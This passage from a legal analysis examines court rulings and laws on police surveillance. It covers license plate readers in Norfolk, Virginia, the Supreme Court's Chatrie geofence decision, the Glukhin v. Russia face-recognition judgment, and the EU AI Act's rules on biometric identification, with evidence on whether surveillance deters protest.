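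The city therefore argued that photographs do not reveal anyone's movements if nobody looks at them. Davis accepted that the city would win at once if this approach was right, but he did not base his decision on it. Instead, he considered what the archive could reveal if police did query it.

### Why 176 cameras did not capture "the whole"

Davis first noted that Carpenter's phone produced 101 locations a day, 30 to 50 times as many as the two or three full reads a day that the cameras made of each driver's plate. To compare Norfolk with Baltimore, he imagined covering every aerial photograph with black paper that had 75 holes, one for each cluster of cameras. He wrote that Norfolk's network "has many thousands more blind spots than it has unblinking eyes".

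He also thought the reads revealed less than phone or aerial records, because they stop when the driver gets out. Police might link a car to one church near a camera, but a camera on a pole outside the church would link the whole congregation to it, and courts allow such cameras. Software that follows people on foot between street cameras would not have this limit, but none of these cases involved it.

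The drivers argued that police could fill the gaps from other sources, as Baltimore's police had. Davis replied that Baltimore's police had a nearly complete record of movements and needed a name, while Norfolk's police can get a name from the plate but would have to find most of the movements elsewhere.

That is a fair reading of the Baltimore decision, but it would let a department assemble near-total tracking from several partial systems, since a court that judged each system alone would find no search. Counting everything police could possibly add would be no better, because a detective can always fill a gap with enough work. A court could instead count only the records that officers can pull up together with a few clicks, because one of the main concerns in Carpenter was how easily police could look back at a person's movements.

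The Policing Project's *Amicus Brief in Schmidt v. City of Norfolk*, which supports the drivers, urges the appeals court to consider the cameras as part of a much broader set of surveillance tools. EPIC (2026), also supporting the drivers, argues that police can combine plate reads with other data to infer who people are.

By Davis's own test, his count of cameras was probably too low. He counted the 75 police-owned clusters but left out other owners' cameras, which more than doubled Arrington's count. If the test is what police could find out, the count should include every camera they can search. Even with those cameras included, most of each journey would go unrecorded.

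Davis treated Virginia's 2025 statute on plate readers as some evidence of what Virginians consider reasonable, though he added that legislatures do not have the last word. He wrote that tracking by plate reader could become too intrusive at some point. He did not say when, only that in Norfolk it was "not today", but he acknowledged that the result might be different if a city had cameras at corner after corner.

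Kerr predicted this uncertainty. Davis said it was impossible to specify how many data points would be too many. Norfolk's police chief therefore cannot know whether the city may lawfully put up 50 more cameras or 500, and will find out only if somebody sues again.

### Two hours of phone data

Five months later, on 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court decided Chatrie's case. A man had robbed a credit union near Richmond, Virginia, in 2019 and left with $195,000. He appeared to be talking on a phone, according to witnesses and security footage, but police could not identify him. They obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to hand over data on every phone in a given area at a given time. This warrant covered a circle 150 metres in radius, which also included a church.

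Google's Location History service recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, to within roughly 20 metres. Google first gave police an hour of data, without names, on 19 users. Police picked nine of them and received two hours of their movements, including those outside the circle. They then asked for the names of three users, including Okello Chatrie.

The other 18 people were incidental to the case. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson pointed out that police had first asked for the wider data and account details of all 19, and narrowed their request only because Google insisted. Even the smaller group's data showed three users travelling to or from homes, a school and a hospital.

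Six justices agreed that police had carried out a search. Kagan wrote for five, and Neil Gorsuch reached the same result for different reasons. The government had argued that two hours was too short to reveal much. Kagan replied that a short trip can be very private and that the Fourth Amendment's protection does not depend on how much police learn. Officers who listen to a phone call for a few minutes still need a warrant. Police can also choose which two hours they want from a record of everything, so the time limit hardly reduces their power. In her view, access to such a record gives the government "a virtual panopticon with which to scrutinize its citizens' activities".

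She also used questions like Kerr's against the government. If tracking became a search only after some number of hours, judges would have to decide whether the limit was two hours or six days, how often the count restarted, and whether state and federal investigators each got their own allowance. The simplest way to avoid those questions was to treat tracking of any length as a search.

The government also argued that Chatrie had given Google his location by switching on an optional service. Earlier cases had held that people lose their privacy in bank records and dialled phone numbers because they share them with a company. Kagan declined to extend that rule to phone location, partly because Google had repeatedly prompted users to turn the service on without telling them how often it would record their location.

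Alito dissented, and Clarence Thomas and Amy Coney Barrett each joined parts of his opinion. The UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* notes that Barrett also wrote her own dissent. Alito thought the period was too short to count as a search and that Chatrie had shared the data voluntarily. He also stressed that police had drawn their circle around a public place. Kagan answered that the circle included the church and that the nine users' data extended beyond the circle.

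The ruling left the Fourth Circuit to decide whether the warrant was adequate. The ruling will have little direct effect on Google, which received more than 11,000 geofence warrants in 2020 but has since moved Location History onto users' own phones and says it can no longer answer warrants for that data. The reasoning is likely to matter more for other archives.

### Whether Norfolk's ruling survives Chatrie

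Neither Kagan's opinion nor the concurrences by Jackson and Gorsuch discuss license plate readers. Some legal scholars and opponents of the readers think the decision could still apply to these cameras, according to The Record's *License plate cameras may be next target*.

Their case starts with Davis's comparison of numbers. Two hours of Location History, recorded every two minutes, comes to about 60 locations. Schmidt's file under Norfolk's 21-day limit would hold about 67 full plate reads. If the Court treats collecting 60 points as a search, a judge can no longer dismiss 67 reads simply because they are few.

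An officer who uses Flock's software to list every car that passed one camera is also doing something close to a geofence search. Kagan worried that police could use Location History to see who went to a gun show or a political rally. Police could learn much the same about those who drove to the rally from a camera on the only road there. Davis found it acceptable that police might link a car to a single church, but that view is harder to defend after a ruling that one short visit deserves protection.

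Coin Center's *Flock is different* observes that people can leave a phone at home or turn off tracking, while drivers must by law display a number plate. But courts have treated this requirement as weakening drivers' privacy claims. A federal judge in Illinois, quoted by Davis, thought it unreasonable to expect privacy in something the law requires drivers to show everyone.

The case for Norfolk rests on where the tracking happens. Kagan distinguished Knotts rather than overruling it, partly because the beeper followed a car only on public roads, a fact she called crucial to that decision. Location History can follow a person to a particular floor of a building. In a footnote she contrasted it with a "public-movements-only technology", a phrase that fits plate readers well. Flock Safety's *What the Supreme Court's Chatrie Decision Actually Means for ALPR Technology* makes the same distinction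 and adds that plate readers cannot monitor anyone continuously.

Kagan also emphasised that users treat Location History as a private journal, which they can read and edit. Gorsuch relied entirely on that control. He would ask whether the government had searched a person's own property, and he thought the data belonged to Chatrie because Chatrie could change, export or delete it. A driver can do none of this with a photograph on a police server, so Gorsuch might well vote the other way in a plate-reader case. A majority for the driver would then need all five justices who signed Kagan's opinion.

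On balance, Chatrie weakens Davis's reasoning but does not overturn it. Kagan rejected the idea that taking a small amount of data from an all-encompassing record is not a search. But the issue in Davis was whether Norfolk's record was all-encompassing at all, and Chatrie does not specify how complete a camera network must be to produce such a record. Whether a network qualifies could differ from city to city and will change as cities add cameras.

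### Plate-reader rulings since Chatrie

Before 2026, the courts were close to unanimous in allowing police to query license plate databases without a warrant. Davis cited a New York ruling from September 2025 which found that nearly every court to consider the matter had allowed it. Virginia's court of appeals approved Norfolk's own cameras a month later.

Trial judges have disagreed since then. Kerr's *Use of Flock Cameras Is Not a Fourth Amendment "Search"* (Reason, 2026) describes *United States v. Riley*, the first ruling after *Chatrie* that he knew of. Police investigating two kidnappings had queried Flock cameras in two California cities and obtained four photographs from each. A federal judge ruled that this was not a search, because the photographs could not provide a detailed log of the defendant's movements.

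The outcome may be right, but that reason is hard to reconcile with Chatrie. Kagan wrote that "[w]hether something is a search does not depend on what it finds". An officer who types in a plate does not know whether the system will return four photographs or four hundred, so under a rule based on what it returns, the officer cannot know beforehand whether to get a warrant.

In October a federal judge in Oklahoma, Sara Hill, reached the opposite conclusion. Sanders (2026), in *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split*, reports that a deputy had looked up a passing car for no apparent reason except its California plate. The system returned more than 50 sightings across several states over a month. Hill called this a form of "indiscriminate mass surveillance" and excluded the evidence. Flock expects an appeals court to overturn her ruling and says it conflicts with the great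 majority of decisions, including several recent ones in Oklahoma.

Bill Lewis, a federal judge in Alabama, rejected Hill's reasoning in late November. A man accused of taking a minor across state lines for sex had asked him to exclude plate data. Lewis wrote that the system provides only "a snapshot of the suspect's location at a discrete time" and declined to speculate about what Flock might be able to do in future.

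| Case | Records at issue | A search? |
|---|---|---|
| Knotts, 1983 | Beeper signal during one car journey | No |
| Jones, 2012 | 28 days of GPS positions | Yes |
| Carpenter, 2018 | At least 7 days of phone mast records | Yes |
| Baltimore, 2021 | 45 days of aerial images, in daylight | Yes |
| Norfolk, January 2026 | 21 days of plate reads in one city | No |
| Chatrie, June 2026 | 2 hours of phone locations | Yes |
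| Riley, September 2026 | 4 plate photographs from each of two cities | No |
| Oklahoma, October 2026 | A month of plate reads from several states | Yes |
| Alabama, November 2026 | Plate reads from a Flock database | No |

The table suggests that the type of record matters more than the length of time, except with plate readers, where judges still seem to respond to the amount of data. Hill had much more revealing records in front of her than the judge in Riley did. She also considered a network that covers many states, while Davis considered one city's cameras. Hill and Davis could both be right about the facts they had.

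Commentators describe the trend differently. The title *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use* (Tokson, 2026) overstates the rulings in the table, although Tokson also counts state cases. *Courts Are Undecided As To Whether Police Need Warrants* (Frank, 2026), which contrasts Hill's decision with one in Ohio that required no warrant, is closer to the position in late November. Kerr, the leading critic of mosaic theory, sees good reason to expect courts to reconsider plate readers because of Chatrie.

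### The appeals, and what a warrant rule would change

Trial judges do not bind one another, so the next important decisions will come from appeals courts. As of early December 2026, the Fourth Circuit does not seem to have ruled on the Norfolk drivers' appeal (No. 26-1227). Soyfer and Frommer filed their opening brief in April, before Chatrie was decided. The outcome is hard to predict because the Fourth Circuit split eight to seven over Baltimore and seven to seven over Chatrie's phone data. The Eleventh Circuit, whose decisions bind Lewis in Alabama, heard argument in another plate-reader case on 29 July and had not ruled by mid-September.

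A ruling for the drivers might not stop the cameras. If the appeals court followed its Baltimore decision closely, it would let Norfolk keep collecting reads but require a warrant to look at the stored ones. The archive would still cover everyone who drives through the city, but an officer could no longer search it just by typing "inv".

Defendants would not always benefit either. Courts often admit evidence from an unlawful search if officers reasonably believed they were following the law. Carpenter won in the Supreme Court, but his conviction stood for that reason, and the same could happen to Chatrie.

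Kagan expressly preserved the exception that lets police act without a warrant in an emergency, which would probably have covered the search for the Brown University gunman. In a less urgent case, a judge would have to decide whether a tip about a grey Nissan with Florida plates was specific enough to justify the search, given how many innocent drivers might match it.

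## A protester in the Moscow metro: European law on face searches

American courts first ask whether police carried out a "search", while European courts start with the record the state keeps of a person. The European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty that binds 46 countries including Britain, generally requires a state to justify any lasting record of a person, even of what they did in public. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which is not an EU body, enforces the treaty. According to *Facial Recognition Technology, Democracy and Human Rights*, by Palmiotto and Menendez Gonzalez, the court gave its first judgment on face recognition in July 2023, in the case of a man who had carried a cardboard figure through the Moscow metro.

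### From a Telegram channel to an arrest

In August 2019 Russian police arrested the activist Konstantin Kotov for repeatedly breaking the rules on public events. Eleven days later Nikolay Glukhin rode the metro with a life-size cardboard figure of Kotov, with a banner saying he faced up to five years in prison for peaceful protests. Photographs and a video of Glukhin appeared on a public Telegram channel, with nothing to identify him. The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Glukhin v. Russia* (2023) describes what happened next.

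| Date in 2019 | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 August | Glukhin carries the figure through the metro |
| 24 August | A police anti-extremism unit reports finding the Telegram pictures and obtaining video from two metro stations |
| 26 August | The unit reports that it has identified him and found his address |
| 27 August | Officers watch the metro video and save stills of him |
| 30 August | Officers call at his home at about 10 a.m. while he is out, then arrest him at a metro station an hour later |
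| 2–5 September | Police request and watch video from 22 cameras at a third station |
| 23 September | A Moscow court fines him 20,000 roubles (about €283) |

Police had Glukhin's name the day before they watched the metro video, so they probably got it from the Telegram pictures. The metro made its recordings for transport security, and the court used them as evidence that he had held a protest.

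The offence was minor. Russian law lets one person protest without telling the authorities, unless they use a "quickly (de)assembled object". The Moscow court decided that the cardboard figure was such an object because it had a prop.

### What the judges inferred without an admission

None of the police reports mentioned face recognition. Glukhin said that police had used it twice, first to identify him from the Telegram pictures and then, through live cameras, to find him in the metro. The Russian government neither confirmed nor denied this, even when the judges asked. Glukhin could hardly prove it, because Russian law did not require police to record face searches or let people see any records.

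The judges accepted both claims. On the first, they noted that police had identified an unnamed man in less than two days and never explained how. They also cited a report by OVD-Info, a Russian human rights group, describing many similar arrests. On the second, Glukhin said officers had told him the cameras identified him. The government had defended the arrest by citing a decree under which metro cameras must identify "target persons", and the judges treated this as an implicit admission.

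The inference about the Telegram pictures is the stronger one. An informer might have recognised Glukhin, but the government could easily have said so. The evidence about the live cameras is more mixed. Live recognition needs a watchlist, and the government said Glukhin was not on any wanted list. But ARTICLE 19's *European Court of Human Rights*, a statement by a free speech group that took part in the case, says police told him he was on one. Officers also knew his address by then, so they may have looked for him at a station he was likely to use.

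Even so, the judges had good reason not to demand more proof. Robert Williams's lawyers could reconstruct the face search in his Detroit case because the Michigan police had kept a report of it. If courts held a missing record against the person bringing the case, a state could avoid losing such cases by never requiring police to keep records of their searches.

### Why the court found two breaches

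The judges found unanimously that Russia had violated Glukhin's freedom of expression and his right to a private life. On expression, they noted that he had protested peacefully and had done nothing wrong except fail to give notice. The Russian courts had considered only the need to punish an offence, not whether he was expressing an opinion.

The privacy ruling rests on an older principle that storing data about someone's private life interferes with it, even if nobody uses the data later. A state can justify the interference if it is lawful, has a legitimate aim and is "necessary in a democratic society". Under this principle, the drivers in Norfolk, Virginia, would have found it much easier to show that the city's cameras interfered with their privacy, although the city could still have argued that the cameras were necessary.

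The judges had strong doubts that Russian law was clear enough. It let police process biometric data "in connection with the administration of justice", which could mean any court case, and the government could not point to any approval procedure. But they based their decision mainly on necessity. They called the face searches particularly intrusive and said that live recognition needs the highest level of justification. The pictures also revealed Glukhin's political opinions, which have extra protection. The state had used these methods to pursue only a minor offence, in which nobody had blocked traffic, damaged property or used violence.

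The court awarded Glukhin €9,800 in damages and €6,400 in costs. Russia had stopped communicating with the court about the case in March 2022 and left the Convention that September, so the judgment matters mainly as guidance for other countries.

That guidance is limited because the judges said they were not deciding whether face recognition is justified in general. Cocito (2024) writes in *Glukhin v. Russia* that they considered the technology highly intrusive but did not rule it out. A police force that searches for a violent offender under detailed rules could well win a similar case.

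### Keeping the data of people never convicted

The Strasbourg court had already ruled on what police may keep in their databases. In 2001 police in England arrested an 11-year-old boy, known as S., for attempted robbery. A court acquitted him, and prosecutors dropped a separate case against Michael Marper. Police refused to destroy their fingerprints and DNA.

In *Case of S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights held that the "blanket and indiscriminate" power to keep the data of unconvicted suspects was disproportionate. *S and Marper v the United Kingdom*, by the children's rights group CRIN, quotes the court's view that keeping such data may be especially harmful to children.

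The case was about fingerprints and DNA, but British judges applied the same reasoning to custody photographs in the 2012 ruling described earlier. In 2020 the Strasbourg court held that storing a police photograph interferes with private life if police can run face recognition on it. These rulings affect who can become a suspect, because if police delete the photograph of someone they wrongly arrested, a later search of their gallery cannot return it as a false match.

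### When a picture becomes biometric data

The EU has its own, more detailed rules. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers businesses and most public bodies, while a separate directive covers police work. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that, under the GDPR, biometric data comes from specific technical processing of a person's physical or behavioural characteristics and allows that person to be uniquely identified.

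An ordinary photograph is therefore personal data but not yet biometric data. The picture of the woman on the kerb at 17:42 produces biometric data only when software computes an embedding of her face to identify her, so old video can yield biometric data years after it was filmed. An embedding of her walk can also count, because the definition includes behaviour. The van's number plate never counts, because it is not a characteristic of a person.

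Purpose limitation is meant to control such reuse. An organisation must collect personal data for a stated purpose and may not use it in a way incompatible with that purpose. A metro operator that films passengers for security could not give the video to an advertiser. The principle restricts the police much less. The GDPR lets national laws permit reuse to investigate crime, and the police directive lets officers use data for a new police purpose if the law authorises it and the use is necessary and proportionate.

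Non-binding guidelines from a Council of Europe committee, which the judges quoted in Glukhin's case, would go further. They would require anyone computing face embeddings from pictures taken for another purpose to have a specific legal basis for the new use. It would not be enough that a picture was on social media or CCTV.

The police directive has a stricter test for biometric identification. Police may use it only where "strictly necessary" and with safeguards, and only if a law authorises it, someone's vital interests are at stake, or the person has clearly made the data public. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, reads "strictly necessary" as indispensable. It wants police to consider alternatives first, such as more officers or better street lighting, and says laws should not allow biometric identification for petty crime.

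The board also considers a face scan a serious interference even if police delete the embedding immediately after finding no match. On that view, the deletion rule for British live cameras reduces the harm to passers-by, but police must still justify scanning them.

### Three rules in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, has separate rules for live identification, searches of recordings and the scraping of faces. According to Biometric Update's *Real time remote biometrics banned in EU*, the European Parliament had wanted a full ban on live identification but accepted exceptions in the final negotiations. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* later postponed the rules on searches of recordings.

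| | Live identification in public | Searches of recordings | Untargeted scraping of faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose use the rule covers | Police | Police | Anyone |
| Lawful for | Three listed purposes | Any crime, some threats, missing people | Nothing |
| Approval | Before use; in emergencies, request within 24 hours | Request before use or within 48 hours, with one large exception | None possible |
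| Applies from | 2 February 2025 | 2 December 2027, or by 2 August 2030 for public systems already in use | 2 February 2025 |

Police may use live face recognition in public places only to look for missing people or victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. A country must first pass a law allowing this. A judge or independent authority must then approve each use, within limits on time, place and the people affected, and two trained people must confirm a match before police act on it. These rules do not cover a shop that runs face recognition for its own purposes, but other rules do.

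The rules for recordings are much looser. The European Commission's *Article 26* page shows that the crime does not have to be serious. Officers need approval to search recordings for someone they already suspect, but not for "the initial identification of a potential suspect" based on verifiable facts linked to the crime. That exception covers the most common kind of face search, in which police have a picture of an unknown offender and want a name.

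Police must still document every search and send regulators annual reports, which would provide the records missing in Glukhin's case. Each search must be linked to a crime, a threat or a missing person, and police may not take action against anyone based only on a match. Countries may pass stricter laws. Police who already have a system when the rules start have until August 2030 to comply, unless they significantly change its design.

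The third rule bans AI systems that build or expand face databases by collecting pictures indiscriminately from the web or CCTV. Clearview built its gallery this way. The rule leaves police free to gather pictures of one suspect. It is less clear whether they may search a database already built by scraping, but the data protection board thinks such a search would fail the test of strict necessity.

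### Glukhin's case under the AI Act

Suppose police in an EU country did what Glukhin said Moscow's police had done, with the whole AI Act in force. Using live cameras to find him would be illegal, because an offence punishable by a fine is far below the four-year minimum. The search with the Telegram pictures would probably be illegal too, because his offence was administrative and the rule requires a link to a crime. But if the country made unannounced protests a crime, that objection would no longer apply. Police would not need approval for the search either, because they did not yet know who he was. Glukhin would then have to rely on the strict necessity test and the Convention.

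Police could also get round the live ban by searching recordings instead. They could run his face through each day's metro footage, learn which station he used in the mornings and wait for him there. The AI Act would treat this as a retrospective search, which it allows for any crime if police request approval within 48 hours. A search after only a minor delay still counts as live, but the Act doesn't specify how many minutes or hours a minor delay can last.

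A search of recordings can also reveal more than a live alert, which gives only a person's present location. Moscow's metro had to keep data for at least 30 days, so one search could reveal a month of journeys. Police requested 20 minutes of video from each of 22 cameras at a single station, more than seven hours in total. Software could search a month of video from the whole network, far more than officers could watch. To find Glukhin, the software would have to compute embeddings for the other passengers as well.

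There are still good reasons to be stricter about live cameras. Officers may stop someone within seconds of an alert, with little time to check it, and people who know they are being watched live may behave differently. Those reasons do not justify letting police search weeks of recordings with so little approval.

### French searches after the October unrest

In October 2026 protests over the cost of living turned into rioting and looting across France. The Korea Times' *How are French police identifying looters?* (2026), an AFP report, describes officers in a Paris control room with access to 80,000 cameras. They often started with a video on TikTok, Instagram or Discord, worked out where somebody had filmed it and looked for the same people on nearby cameras. One officer followed four youths carrying loot almost to their homes. (Police in Vienne, near Lyon, needed no cameras to catch a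 masked 19-year-old, who walked past their station with bags of stolen clothes.)

The justice minister, Gérald Darmanin, announced that police would also use face recognition to compare images on social media with their database of mugshots. According to CaraComp's *Facial Recognition CCTV Ban* (2026), French law restricts face recognition on cameras that analyse crowds until the end of 2030, but lets police search the mugshot database with a still image. The AI Act's rules on recordings did not yet apply, so French law and the police directive governed these searches.

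Police also used software called Système V. Filankembo (2026) reports in *La police française utilise une puissante IA pour retrouver facilement les pilleurs* that it can find a looter from a short written prompt and analyse thousands of hours of video. A search by clothing probably falls outside the AI Act's rule on recordings, because it does not compare anyone with a database of known people. But it can lead officers to a frame with a clear face, and they can then search for that face in such a database.

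The legal position depends heavily on whose face police search for. The privacy group La Quadrature du Net understood Darmanin to mean that police would identify people taking part in the protests, while AFP described a search for looters. Glukhin's case is a strong argument against searching for peaceful protesters, but not against searching for someone filmed breaking into a shop. Both groups appear in the same videos, and officers select which faces to search for. There seem to be no public figures on how many people police searched for or how many suspects face recognition identified.

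In March 2025, Hungary's parliament banned events like Budapest Pride and let police use face recognition to identify people who attended. Campaigners argued that the searches could be fast enough to count as live identification, which the AI Act forbids for such a minor offence.

### Whether to allow searches of recordings

The best argument for allowing these searches is that they begin with evidence of a crime. Police who cannot search for a face may have to publish it, which exposes the person to far more people. The Strasbourg judges themselves thought it "beyond dispute" that fighting organised crime and terrorism depends heavily on modern identification techniques.

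In September 2026, Interpol ran more than 108,000 faces from jihadist propaganda through its face recognition system and identified 126 suspected foreign fighters, or about one for every 860 faces, according to *L'IA d'INTERPOL a passé au crible 108 000 images* (Loupia, 2026). People could not easily have compared that many faces with police records by eye. But the 126 are only suspects, and some of the other faces may have belonged to captives or bystanders.

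Opponents doubt that police will follow the rules. La Quadrature du Net's *Pourquoi nous sommes contre la reconnaissance faciale* (2026) calls for an outright ban rather than better legal safeguards. Recent French reporting supports this doubt. Ariane Lavrilleux of the news site Disclose says that officers illegally use a face recognition tool on their work phones. La Brèche's *Les forces de l’ordre « utilisent illégalement un outil de reconnaissance faciale »* (2026) retells her account of Ahmed, an 18-year-old apprentice pastry cook whom police photographed in Marseille in 2025. They let him go once they saw that he was in the country legally.

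A ban is easier to monitor than safeguards, because any use would break it, whereas an outsider can rarely tell an authorised search from an unauthorised one. But a government that ignores safeguards might ignore a ban too, and a ban would stop police from identifying some violent offenders. The AI Act neither requires independent approval for first identifications nor limits searches to serious crimes. Doing both would meet many of the objections and let police identify more of these offenders than a ban would.

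For peaceful protesters, the case for a ban is much stronger. In 2020 the UN's human rights chief recommended that states never use face recognition to identify them, and that police use existing recordings only to identify people suspected of serious crimes. Those limits would have protected Glukhin and still allowed police to search for a rioter who had seriously hurt somebody.

### Evidence on whether it deters protest

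The Strasbourg judges wrote that using face recognition to arrest peaceful protesters "could have a chilling effect", but they cited no measurements. OVD-Info's report, which they quoted, shows why people might stay away. OVD-Info counted 219 cases in 2018 in which Russian police detained people after a protest had ended, and says the practice became widespread in 2020. Police took people from workplaces, university classes and, in one case, a school lesson. Charges could come up to a year later, so protesters had to wait a long time to know they were safe. However, OVD-Info did not count people who stayed at home, and in many cases it had to infer that police had used face recognition.

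The best statistical evidence comes from China. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman compared local governments' purchases of face recognition with records of unrest, and found that governments bought more of it after unrest. Good weather usually brings people out to protest, but it then led to less unrest in places that had bought more of the technology than elsewhere. That suggests face recognition suppresses protest, but it might do so by helping police arrest organisers rather than by frightening everyone else.

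Evidence from democracies is weaker. In a 2019 survey for the London Policing Ethics Panel, an advisory body, 38% of Londoners aged 16 to 24 said they would stay away from events where police used live face recognition. People often do not act as they tell surveys they will, and the question did not cover searches of recordings.

The threat does not always keep people away. Organisers estimated that well over 100,000 people joined Budapest's banned Pride march in June 2025, the largest in its history, and police later said they would not fine those who had attended. The ban may have drawn many of them, and being in a large crowd, unlike protesting alone as Glukhin did, can make each person feel less likely to be singled out.
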